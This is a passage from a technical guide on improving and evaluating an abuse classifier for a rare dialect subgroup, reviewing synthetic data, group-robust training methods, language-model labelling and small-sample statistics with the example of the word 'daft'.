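On these averages, the three methods that started from individual photographs did better than AugMix, so their results look less negative than the main conclusion suggests. One of them did worse than AugMix on only one task, by less than a point. Generating from a description alone did worst. But each task had only about 110 test photographs, always the same ones, so small differences mean little.

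The results also depended on the classifier. With a different classifier, images from gpt-image-1.5 raised macro-recall for severe bleeding to 82.5%, compared with 63.1% for copies of real photographs. For torso injuries, however, macro-recall was lower with the generated images (47.0%) than with copies (67.7%).

Zhang and colleagues suggest that synthetic images often fail to help because they show textbook cases. They picked about 50 of the best images from each of five generation methods and tested them on classifiers trained with AugMix on real photographs. Recall was 11 to 45% higher on the synthetic images than on comparable real ones. The generators tended to produce clean, well-lit wounds, whereas dirt or a bad camera angle often obscured the real ones.

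This explanation is plausible but incomplete. People chose images that looked coherent and fitted their labels, which would favour easy cases. Img2Img also produced some of the easiest images, yet it did better than AugMix on average in the table, so a method can apparently make easy images and still help a little.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the generators 500 real photographs of welds per class. AugMix reached 80.5%, while the five generative methods they tested scored between 75.4 and 77.8%, so extreme scarcity was not the only cause either. Welds, like imitation wounds, are probably rare in image generators' training data. For the company, the equivalent of AugMix would be copies or simple word edits, and synthetic comments would have to beat those to be worth generating.

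### Checking for harm before generating

Synthetic examples for one group can make a classifier worse for everyone else. He and colleagues designed Targeted Data Generation to estimate this risk first and to keep people in charge of the labels:

1. Group the validation examples by the classifier's internal representation of them, and find clusters with many errors.
2. Add half of a cluster's real examples to the training data and retrain the classifier.
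3. Measure generalisation, which is the gain in accuracy on the rest of the cluster, and interference, which is the loss of accuracy on the validation data as a whole.
4. Choose clusters with high generalisation and low interference.
5. Use sentences from a chosen cluster to prompt GPT-3 for similar ones. A person labels the results and adds those that the classifier gets wrong.

They recruited 12 people, who each spent up to 90 minutes on one cluster. Two clusters came from a sentiment dataset and ten from MultiNLI. The table gives accuracy on separate test examples.

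| Method | Sentiment clusters | All sentiment | MultiNLI clusters | All MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 81.5% | 93.8% | 60.6% | 93.5% |
| Reweighting | 80.4% | 93.5% | 58.6% | 93.5% |
| Paraphrasing | 80.0% | 92.3% | 53.3% | 86.5% |
| Targeted Data Generation | 83.0% | 94.3% | 64.9% | 93.6% |

When He and colleagues started from random sentiment examples instead of the chosen cluster, accuracy on all sentiment examples fell to 93.2%. The check also ruled out a third dataset, pairs of questions from Quora, because every way of clustering it had high interference. People had labelled similar pairs inconsistently, and a trial run of the generation step brought no clear benefit.

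One rejected approach resembles the company's plan to enlarge only the abusive dialect cell. He and colleagues tried clusters whose examples all had the same label. On the sentiment data, adding data for such a cluster raised accuracy on the rest of the cluster by 13 percentage points on average, but lowered accuracy on the whole validation set by 19. They attribute both changes to label imbalance, which makes the classifier predict the cluster's label more often on all inputs. On MultiNLI, validation accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

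The company could measure interference well, since it has plenty of ordinary comments to check for a drop in accuracy. It couldn't measure generalisation with five comments, because splitting them leaves only two or three to test on. Dialect speakers would also have to do the labelling, and their judgements would add information. The experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-3's sentences and how much from the people who labelled them.

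### Letting the pretrained model classify directly

A small classifier trained on synthetic comments learns the dialect from the large model's imitation of it. The company could instead use the large model to classify each real comment as abusive or not. Generator bias would then not matter, because the model would not have to imitate how dialect speakers write. The company could also use its 20 dialect comments to test the model, or put a few of them in the prompt.

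Cost, the usual reason to prefer a small classifier, is a weak one when the subgroup is rare. Dialect comments are 0.2% of the total, so sending only those to the large model would cost about 1/500 as much as sending everything. Even if an imprecise dialect detector flagged 2% of comments, the fraction would be only 1/50.

Lago and colleagues cite research by Gilardi's team as evidence that language models are effective annotators in general, but the evidence on dialects is less reassuring. In the earlier comparison of reasoning problems in African American English, models lost more accuracy when speakers wrote the dialect themselves than when a program produced it from rules. A 2026 study found that models reproduce racial stereotypes when they annotate text. Pretrained classifiers for tables can also perform poorly on some groups, as TabPFN-3's low worst-group accuracy showed.

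A direct comparison between classifying with a language model and training a second classifier on its synthetic text would be more informative. Timoneda, He and colleagues, and Lago and colleagues all generated training text, but none reported how well the generating model itself classified the test examples, so we can't tell from their results whether training a second classifier was worthwhile. Their generators are also older or smaller than the best models now available, which may be better at both writing and classifying.

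The company can run a quick first test by asking the large model to label its 20 dialect comments. Twenty is too few for a precise result, because a model that catches 55% of dialect abuse would still catch all five abusive comments about 5% of the time. A bad result would be more informative than a good one. If the model labels "Ey up, tha daft apeth" as abuse, it probably hasn't learned how speakers use "daft", and the harmless dialect comments it writes are unlikely to help a classifier distinguish harmless comments from abuse.

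If the model does well but the company still needs a small classifier, perhaps because replies must be instant, the model can label real dialect comments that nobody has labelled yet. The labels may contain errors, but the wording and situations would come from actual speakers.

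## Borrowing from larger groups

The company also has 9,980 real comments that are not in the dialect. It can assume that the dialect shares something with these larger groups and use its few dialect comments to estimate only what differs, instead of generating more dialect comments. If that assumption is wrong, borrowing adds errors. Chatterji and colleagues showed that how much the larger groups can help depends partly on how far their comments overlap with the dialect ones.

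A word that means something different in the dialect is a hard test for any such assumption. Suppose "daft" appears in 500 of the 4,995 abusive comments outside the dialect and 50 of the 4,985 harmless ones, so 91% of the non-dialect comments containing it are abusive. In the dialect the word is friendly, and it appears in 5 of the 15 harmless comments and none of the 5 abusive ones.

### Partial pooling

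Partial pooling, also known as shrinkage, is a standard statistical method for estimating an average in a small group. It mixes the group's own average with the average over all groups:

estimate = *w* × own average + (1 − *w*) × overall average, where *w* = *n*/(*n* + σ²/τ²).

Here *n* is the number of examples from the group, σ² is the variance of individual examples within a group, and τ² is the variance of the groups' true averages.

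The weight *w* balances the chance error in the group's own average, which has variance σ²/*n*, against the error in the overall average due to differences between groups, which has variance τ². The formula gives the *w* that minimizes the mixture's expected squared error, *w*²σ²/*n* + (1 − *w*)²τ².

If σ²/τ² is 20, five examples get a weight of 5/25, or 0.2, and 20 examples get 20/40, or 0.5. The table gives the expected squared errors as multiples of τ².

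| Examples from the group | Weight on own average | Error of own average | Error of overall average | Error of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.17 |

With five examples, the mixture has an error of 0.8, a fifth of the error of the group's own average. Most of that reduction comes from the other groups, since ignoring the five examples would give an error of 1.0.

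The method assumes that the dialect differs from the other groups by a typical amount, and that the company knows what that amount is. Two groups provide only one difference, which is too little to estimate τ², so the company would need comments from several dialects or regions.

For "daft", the average is the share of comments containing the word that are abusive. In the dialect, that share is 0 out of 5, so the estimate is 0.2 × 0% + 0.8 × 91%, or 73%. The company would need 17 harmless uses in a row to bring the estimate below 50%.

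Yet the five comments are strong evidence. If "daft" were as abusive in the dialect as elsewhere, five harmless uses in a row would have a probability of about 6 in a million. The formula gives them little weight because a ratio of 20 implies that the word's abuse rate varies between dialects by only about 6 percentage points, which rules out a complete reversal. In a model that allowed a few words to reverse their meaning, the five comments would determine the estimate. The company would have to build in that possibility beforehand, and the model might then also infer reversals from coincidences.

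### Extrapolation in feature space

Wei (2021), in *Good-Enough Example Extrapolation*, proposed borrowing the larger group's spread instead of its average. The method takes an example from the larger group, measures how it differs from that group's mean, and adds the difference to the small group's mean:

new point = example − mean of larger group + mean of small group.

Suppose the other abusive comments average 10 words and 2 insults, while the five dialect ones average 6 words and 3 insults. An ordinary abusive comment with 14 words and 1 insult then gives the new point

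(14, 1) − (10, 2) + (6, 3) = (10, 2).

Doing this with all 4,995 other abusive comments would bring the dialect cell to 5,000. The new points would vary in every direction in which those comments vary, whereas SMOTE's points, interpolated between five comments, would vary in at most four directions.

The five comments are needed only to estimate a mean, which consists of 768 numbers in a 768-dimensional embedding. Estimating the spread as well would add 295,296 variances and covariances. The mean is still rough, because its standard error in each direction is 45% (1/√5) of the standard deviation of individual comments. All the new points share this error, so adding more of them doesn't reduce it.

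Wei tested the method on classes, not subgroups, in three datasets: requests to a voice assistant (SNIPS), news headlines (HuffPost) and sentences describing a relation between two things (FewRel). In each dataset, Wei kept all the examples in half of the classes and cut each of the other classes to a fixed number of examples. The table gives overall accuracy with 20 examples in each rare class, averaged over five runs.

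| Added points | SNIPS | HuffPost | FewRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 88.9% | 27.3% | 49.6% |
| Midpoints between two examples | 89.3% | 27.0% | 49.1% |
| Examples with random noise | 89.1% | 31.9% | 53.0% |
| Extrapolated points | 90.6% | 32.7% | 56.3% |

Adding random noise, which uses no data from other classes, provides most of the gain on HuffPost and half of it on FewRel. The comparison may also understate the benefit of noise, because Wei made up to 63 extrapolated sets on FewRel but only five noisy ones, and found in a separate test that noise kept helping up to about 16. Wei also reported gains from extrapolation with as few as 10 examples per rare class, but advised against adopting it as a standard choice before fuller comparisons. These results are five years old and come from classifiers trained on the fixed embeddings of an early language model.

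The assumption might hold better for subgroups than for the classes Wei used, because abusive comments in two dialects probably vary in more similar ways than headlines about travel and health do.

The outcome for "daft" depends on the classifier. Suppose the company fills both dialect cells in this way and trains a separate classifier for the dialect, with the number of times "daft" appears as one feature. The count averages 0.1 in the other abusive comments and 0 in the abusive dialect ones, so an ordinary insult containing "daft" once becomes an abusive dialect point with a count of 0.9. Most of the harmless points have a count of 0.32, so a real greeting with one "daft" is closest to an abusive point, and a nearest-neighbour classifier would probably get it wrong. A linear classifier would do better because the harmless points average 0.33 and the abusive ones 0, as in the real dialect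 comments. A higher count would therefore indicate a harmless comment.

### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network first turns a comment into a list of features, and its last layer then adds these up with weights to produce a score. Last-layer retraining assumes that the features suit every group and only the weights are wrong. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used this procedure:

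1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new last layer to a smaller set with the same number of examples from every cell, preferably examples that the network has not seen.

They supported the assumption with an experiment on bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird during training. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on photographs where the two could differ and 94% on photographs with a plain grey background, so it had learned to recognise the birds but relied on the background when there was one. This network was pretrained on ImageNet, but small networks without pretraining gave similar results on most of the artificial problems the team tried. The main exception was a problem that combined a shortcut that was always right with a real feature that was much harder to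 learn.

In 2022 results on the standard benchmarks, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. Fitting the new layer required validation data with known groups.

To investigate why the method works, Hill and colleagues later varied the balance between rare and common cells in both the original training set and the retraining set, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining brought significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. It is therefore a way to benefit from balanced data with little compute, but the company would still have to find the dialect comments needed for that balance. Balancing only the labels would not help the company, because its labels are already balanced. On MultiNLI,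 whose labels are also balanced, Hill and colleagues found that ordinary training beat every version of retraining that balanced labels alone.

### How many examples the last layer needs

With 768 features, the last layer of a two-class model has 769 parameters, one weight per feature plus a constant. That is far fewer than the whole network has, but the company's balanced set would have only 20 comments, five from each cell. With so many features, some choice of weights will almost always classify 20 comments perfectly, even if their labels are random. Kirichenko and colleagues added a penalty that sets many weights to zero and averaged the layers they fitted to ten different balanced samples, but neither step makes the five comments from a cell more representative.

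Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the method on groups almost this small. They made eight image datasets with 800 training images each, in which every rare cell had 8 training and 2 validation images. Retraining the last layer raised average worst-group accuracy across the eight datasets from 19.0% to 31.4%. On a ninth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, the smallest cell had 93 training images and accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.8%.

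The comparison doesn't show how many examples are enough, because the follicle images differ from the others in more ways than their number. The test also put the method at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender reused images from the first stage of training so that every method had the same data, and they adjusted the existing last layer instead of starting a new one. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 retraining images correctly, so there was little error left to learn from. On the follicle images, its accuracy started at 81.6%.

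The company could avoid reusing comments by leaving all 20 dialect comments out of the first stage. The experiment with matching backgrounds suggests that a network can learn useful features without seeing any exceptions. But then the company would have no dialect comments left for testing.

"Daft" is a harder problem than a misleading background. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's scores on Waterbirds were close to a score for the bird plus a score for the background, so giving the background less weight was enough. But if the last layer receives separate features for "daft" and the dialect, it can only add their effects, and "daft" changes the score by the same amount in both groups. To treat the word as friendly only in the dialect, the layer needs a feature that already combines the two. A pretrained language model might supply one, because it represents each word in context.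 Otherwise, the retrained layer can't make "daft" less suspicious in the dialect without making it less suspicious for everyone.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) usually trains the whole network but changes its objective. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

min over θ of max over *g* of *L_g*(θ),

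where θ stands for the model's parameters and *L_g* for the average loss on group *g*. Sagawa and colleagues did this with a weight *q_g* for each group. At each step, their algorithm multiplies a group's weight by exp(η*L_g*), where η is a small constant, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the model using the weighted losses. If one group's loss stays 1 higher than another's and η is 0.01, the ratio of their weights grows by a factor of 2.7 over 100 updates. Fixed loss weights usually depend on each group's size, whereas these depend on how badly the model is doing on each group.

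The method assumes that one model can serve every group, and that a group's training loss indicates how well the model will do on new examples from that group. The second assumption fails when a network memorises its training data, because every group's training loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop the network from fitting every training example, for example by ending training early. The table gives the worst-group test accuracy they reported in 2019.

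| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Even with a strong penalty on large parameters, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a constant. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

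With *C* = 2, which gave the best validation result in one comparison, the correction is 0.27 for the cell of 56 photographs and 0.03 for the largest cell, which has 3,498. For the five comments in the abusive dialect cell, it would be 0.89. That cell would then count as the worst unless another cell's loss were nearly 0.9 higher, so its ranking would depend more on its size than on the model's performance on it.

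### A loss measured on five examples

Suppose the model's loss is 0.1 on 80% of all abusive dialect comments and 2.1 on the other 20%, which are harder. The true average is 0.5. An estimate from five random comments has a standard error of 0.36, compared with 0.01 for 4,995 comments. There is a 33% chance that none of the five is hard, in which case the measured loss is 0.1 and group DRO may shift weight from this group to others. There is a 26% chance that at least two are hard, in which case the measured loss is 0.9 or more. Training on these five comments makes the measurement less reliable, because the model can lower its loss on them by memorising them.

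A single wrong label can have a similar effect. If the model has a loss of 5 on a mislabelled comment, that comment adds 1 to the average loss of a five-comment cell, and group DRO will keep increasing the cell's weight until the model fits the error. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that outliers tend to dominate the worst case, and cites a method by Zhai and colleagues that discards the examples with the highest loss. In a five-comment cell, discarding one comment removes a fifth of the data, and that comment might be the cell's only example of a threat.

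Delzer and Bender also tested group DRO. The table gives worst-group test accuracy when the methods were given the correct group label for every image. Each dataset has two classes, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Dataset and misleading feature | Rare cells | Images in smallest cell | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 2 | 8 | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% |
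| Squares | 1 | 8 | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Smiling faces (watermark) | 2 | 8 | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| Smiling faces (watermark) | 1 | 8 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 2 | 8 | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 1 | 8 | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital) | 2 | 8 | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital) | 1 | 8 | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% |
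| Follicles (size) | none created | 93 | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

Group DRO averaged 46.1% on the eight datasets with 8 images in the smallest cell, well above retraining the last layer but below random guessing. The scores are erratic, partly because Delzer and Bender chose settings using two validation images per rare cell. They applied group DRO to networks that had already finished ordinary training and often had little loss left to reduce, so training with it from the start might have worked better.

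Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which Bender helped to develop, had the best average on the same eight datasets, 63.0%, but it uses outside information. A generator alters each image until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher then checks whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training set with its old label. The teacher would normally be a human expert, but in these tests it was a network trained on balanced data. Some of the gain therefore probably came from rare images that the other methods didn't have.

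"Daft" breaks group DRO's assumption that one model can serve everyone, unless the model can recognise the dialect. Suppose it can't, and has to give every comment containing "daft" the same probability of being abusive. Minimising the average loss would put that probability at about 90%. If the model's loss on all other comments is negligible, group DRO would instead lower it until the losses of the two cells in conflict were equal:

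0.1 × −ln(*p*) = 0.33 × −ln(1 − *p*), which gives *p* ≈ 0.30.

The left side is the loss on the other abusive comments, a tenth of which contain "daft". The right side is the loss on the harmless dialect comments, a third of which contain it. At the usual threshold of 50%, the model would now pass the five friendly comments but also miss the 500 abusive ones. A model that can recognise the dialect could learn both meanings of "daft", but it could also memorise the five comments.

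### When nobody recorded the groups

Group DRO and last-layer retraining on balanced cells both need to know which examples belong to the dialect. If the company never recorded this, it could try to infer the groups from the model's behaviour:

- Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.
- Automatic Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer and weights each example in proportion to exp(−γ*p*), where *p* is the first model's probability for the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with a *p* of 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with a *p* of 0.9.
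- GEORGE clusters the network's features within each class and applies group DRO to the clusters.

Hill and colleagues attribute the success of Automatic Feature Reweighting to implicit balancing, since rare groups contain more of the examples that a first model gets wrong.

Rao and colleagues compared AIA² with JTT, GEORGE and group DRO. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over five runs and includes focal loss as a simple alternative.

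| Method | HateXplain | WWW2015 | HumAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | 54.3% | 78.4% | 69.5% |
| Group DRO with recorded groups | 54.9% | 76.7% | 71.5% |
| GEORGE | 56.4% | 78.8% | 70.4% |
| JTT | 52.0% | 79.4% | 68.7% |

GEORGE, which doesn't use the recorded groups, did better than group DRO on two of the three datasets, possibly because its clusters lie within classes and so resemble cells, while the recorded groups mix all the labels. But the standard deviation between runs was 0.9 to 2.4 points for these three methods, so their ranking is uncertain. The average subgroup in each dataset also had more than 1,000 examples.

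Much smaller groups are harder to find. Delzer and Bender tried to infer groups by clustering heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced the classifier. They found no usable groups in four of their eight datasets with tiny subgroups. In another, only 20% of the 30 images assigned to one rare subgroup belonged there. The clusters sometimes followed a different pattern, such as a black bar across a few tissue images.

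JTT would have a similar problem with the dialect. If the first model misclassified 500 of the company's 10,000 comments, the 5 abusive comments in the dialect would make up at most 1% of them. JTT would give most of the extra weight to difficult or mislabelled comments in standard English.

The list might also include all 55 harmless comments containing "daft", only five of which are in the dialect. If each of the 55 counted 20 times, their total weight would be 1,100, compared with 500 for the abusive comments containing the word. The second model might then learn to treat "daft" as harmless in standard English too.

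## Collecting real examples and testing whether augmentation helped

The company is considering augmentation because it has few dialect comments, but having so few also makes it hard to tell whether augmentation worked. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency. In their example, a hospital adds synthetic patients to a small training set and its model improves in internal tests. If another clinic then uses the model on different patients, the improvement may disappear or reverse, and nobody can find out beforehand without real data from that clinic.

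They consider augmentation viable when a team has enough real examples for testing but not for training, such as when it has hundreds but training would require thousands. The company's 20 dialect comments are too few for either.

### What 20 comments can show

Suppose the company keeps all 20 dialect comments for testing and the classifier gets 16 right. Its measured accuracy is 80%, but another 20 comments could give a different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion that works fairly well in small samples, is

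(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.8, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the interval runs from 58% to 92%, so the classifier could be anywhere from slightly better than a coin toss to very good. For the abusive comments alone, 4 right out of 5 gives an interval from 38% to 96%.

Showing that one classifier is better than another takes more data. If augmentation raises the true accuracy from 80% to 90%, and the company tests the two classifiers on separate sets of comments, each set needs about

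(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1)/0.1² = 196 comments.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Detecting a rise from 80% to 85% would take about 900 comments per classifier.

Testing both classifiers on the same comments takes fewer comments than testing them on separate sets, because neither can score higher just by getting an easier set. Only the comments on which they disagree contribute to the difference between their scores. Suppose augmentation corrects the answer on 12% of comments and introduces an error on 2%, a net gain of 10 points. The per-comment variance of the difference is then 0.12 + 0.02 − 0.1² = 0.13, compared with 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 for separate sets. About 110 comments are enough, instead of nearly 400 across two sets.

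McNemar's test uses only these disagreements. If the classifiers are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. Suppose the old classifier misses all 5 abusive dialect comments and the new one catches all 5. The chance of 5 disagreements all favouring the same classifier is 2 × (½)⁵, or 6.25%, so even this result is not significant at the usual 5% level. With 6 out of 6, the chance would be 3.1%, which is significant.

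### Choosing what to compare

As with SMOTE, a fair test of synthetic text also needs a comparison with the same number of copies of real texts. In *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, synthetic texts beat focal loss by 0.219 in one condition but beat copies of the real texts by only 0.024.

The two classifiers should also get the same amount of training. *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (2026) tests whether synthetic notes add anything to real ones by giving every model the same number of training steps, so the model without synthetic notes sees its real notes repeatedly. Another of its experiments tests whether synthetic notes can replace real ones by keeping the total number of notes fixed while reducing the real share from 100% to 5%.

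### Using each comment for both purposes

Cross-validation uses every comment for both training and testing. The company could divide its dialect comments into five parts, each with one abusive comment and three harmless ones. It would train on four parts, along with the other groups' comments, and test on the fifth. After five rounds, each dialect comment has been tested once, on a classifier that was not trained on it. Repeating this with new divisions shows how much the result depends on how the comments were divided.

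Repetition doesn't add comments, though. Ten repeats produce 200 predictions, and if 160 are right, the Wilson formula with *n* = 200 gives a range from 74% to 85%. This range is too narrow because the formula treats ten predictions about one comment as predictions about ten different comments. Each round also trains on only 4 of the 5 abusive comments, so it tests a slightly weaker classifier than the one the company would use.

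Trying many methods makes a lucky score more likely, just as trying many SMOTE settings does. Suppose the company tests ten augmentation methods on its 20 comments, and all ten have a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors were independent, there would be a 90% chance that at least one method scored 90% or more. Real classifiers tend to fail on the same comments, which makes this less likely, but the best method's score will still tend to be too high. The company could choose the method inside each training portion and keep the test portion for the final measurement, but with four abusive comments to compare the methods on, the choice would be close to random. With so little data, it's better to pick one method beforehand and test only that.

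### When test examples leak into training

Cross-validation fails if the company augments its data before dividing it, as in the earlier example of duplicated comments. Paraphrases leak in the same way. For example, "Shut thi gob, tha gormless lump" might go into the test portion while "Shut thi trap, tha brainless lump" stays in the training portion. Synthetic comments can also end up in the test portion, which probably inflated Timoneda's scores.

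*Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues, 2020) found the same inflation on random data as the radiomics simulation described earlier. Applying SMOTE before the split gave an AUC of 0.95, while applying it after the split gave 0.48.

Vandewiele and colleagues then examined studies that predicted preterm birth from electrical signals of the uterus, using a public collection of 300 recordings. Only 38 of the recordings came from pregnancies that ended early. Eleven studies seemed to have oversampled before splitting the data into training and test sets, and Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt all of them. The table shows the AUC for the six that reported it for the whole collection.

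| Classifier and oversampler | Published | Rebuilt, oversampled first | Rebuilt, split first | No oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
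| Discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The rebuilt models came close to the published scores only with the leak, and most were little better than guessing without it. Some published descriptions were incomplete, so the rebuilt models may differ from the originals in details, but Vandewiele and colleagues filled the gaps as favourably as they could. Oversampling after the split raised the AUC slightly in all eleven cases, though gains this small are uncertain with only 38 preterm births.

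The mistake remains common. Intharah and colleagues based their 37% estimate on the full texts of 110 papers that applied SMOTE or similar methods. The 95% interval is 26% to 48%, and they found no clear decline over time. In 46 of the 110 papers, the test data had also been resampled, so the scores don't measure performance on the mix of cases expected in use.

To keep test data from leaking into training, the company should set its test comments aside first and keep them out of every prompt, generator and choice of settings. It should also record which real comments each synthetic one came from, so that in cross-validation it can delete every paraphrase whose original is in the test portion. If it fitted a generator to all the comments, or put all five abusive ones in a prompt, it would have to generate the synthetic comments again for each split, using only that split's training comments.

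Splitting the data can't prevent leaks through a pretrained model, which may have been trained on the company's public comments. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, could rule out this kind of leak for GPT-3.5 on only two of their eight datasets. Testing on comments posted after the model's training data ends is safer.

### Synthetic test sets

A generator could also supply the missing test examples. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) propose this for tabular data in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* They fit a CTGAN to the whole real test set, generate enough rows to make every subgroup as large as the largest, and evaluate the classifier on those rows. They acknowledge that this adds no information, but the estimate may be less noisy than one from the small group alone. The generator can learn from all the groups how features relate to outcomes,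 so it needs the small group's rows only to learn how that group differs.

They checked the method against much larger sets of real data. Across five medical and financial datasets, the synthetic rows generally gave more accurate estimates for small subgroups than the few real rows did. For combinations of two attributes, such as race and sex, the average error in measured accuracy was 11.9 points with synthetic rows and 20.3 with real ones. Sampling noise alone can't explain the second figure, because they counted only combinations with at least 100 rows, and an accuracy measured on 100 independent rows should usually fall within 10 points of the truth.

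Results also depend heavily on the choice of generator. In a comparison on five racial groups, CTGAN's error was about 1 point for each of the two smallest groups but nearly 18 for a group with 9% of the rows. Two other generators had errors of 16 to 38 points for every group. A company can compare generators by how closely their output matches held-out real data, but this again requires real data.

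For subgroups with fewer than 10 real test rows, van Breugel and colleagues advise collecting more. They trained several generators and used the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. For such groups, the range was 10 to 20 percentage points wide. Even that may be too narrow, because generators trained on the same five comments could all put "tha" in 80% of the dialect abuse they produce, even if the true share is different.

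The company would also have a problem if the same language model wrote both its training and its test comments. If the model put "mardy" in every line, a classifier trained on its comments would do well on the test comments regardless of how real speakers write.

### Real comments with labels from a model

Another possibility is to test on real dialect comments that a language model has labelled, and to correct for the model's mistakes with a few human labels:

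corrected accuracy = accuracy by the model's labels on all comments + (accuracy by human labels − accuracy by the model's labels) on the comments that people also labelled.

Suppose a language model labels 1,000 comments, and the classifier is 88% accurate by those labels. Dialect speakers label 50 of the same comments. On those 50, the classifier is 90% accurate by the model's labels and 84% accurate by the speakers' labels. The model's labels overstate accuracy by 6 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 comments is 88 − 6 = 82%.

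How much this saves depends on how often the language model is wrong. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, an estimate of its accuracy from human labels alone has a variance of 0.16 per comment. If the language model mislabels 10% of comments, and its mistakes raise the classifier's measured accuracy as often as they lower it, the correction has a variance of 0.10. The 50 human labels then give about the same precision as 80 would alone. If the language model mislabels 20%, the variance is 0.20, which is higher than with human labels alone, so the company would do better to ignore the language model's labels.

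More elaborate corrections work better, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no correction can save more than half of the human labels if the labelling model is no more accurate than the model under test. In that case, 50 labels with a correction are worth at most 100 without one. The savings in their experiments were smaller still.

The corrections also have to come from the group being tested, because a language model may label standard English well and the dialect badly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for how often the labelling model approves right answers and how often it approves wrong ones, and lets both rates vary between kinds of output. Estimating how often it approves wrong answers requires wrong answers to check, and a classifier that gets 16 of 20 dialect comments right provides only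 four.

The examples in the prompt can also cause large errors. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a language model judged whether answers were acceptable after seeing a few examples. When most of the examples were acceptable, the measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, although the answers were the same. Mostly unacceptable examples caused no comparable error. The paper recommends using balanced examples, trying at least four different sets of them, and checking the results against human judgements for each population of interest. The company would therefore need human labels on dialect comments.

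### Finding more real comments

Model-made labels help only if the company has unlabelled dialect comments, in which case people can label some of them. Suppose its archive holds a million comments, 2,000 of them in the dialect. Abuse will be much rarer in the archive than in the company's balanced training data. If 5% of the dialect comments are abusive, the archive contains 100 abusive dialect comments, and someone reading at random would find one in every 10,000 comments.

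Searching for dialect comments first can shorten the reading time. Suppose a simple dialect detector, based on words such as "tha" and "thi", finds 80% of the dialect comments and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 11,580 comments, including 80 abusive dialect ones. Finding 50 of these would mean reading about 7,200 comments, which would take 20 hours at ten seconds each, compared with about 1,400 hours if the comments were read at random.

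The comments that a search finds are not typical, because the detector misses lighter dialect and unusual spellings. This does little harm in training, but a test set made this way could overstate how well the classifier treats speakers who use only one dialect word. The company can find some of the missed comments elsewhere, such as in threads about local news or among other comments by known dialect speakers. It should also read a random sample of the comments the detector rejected.

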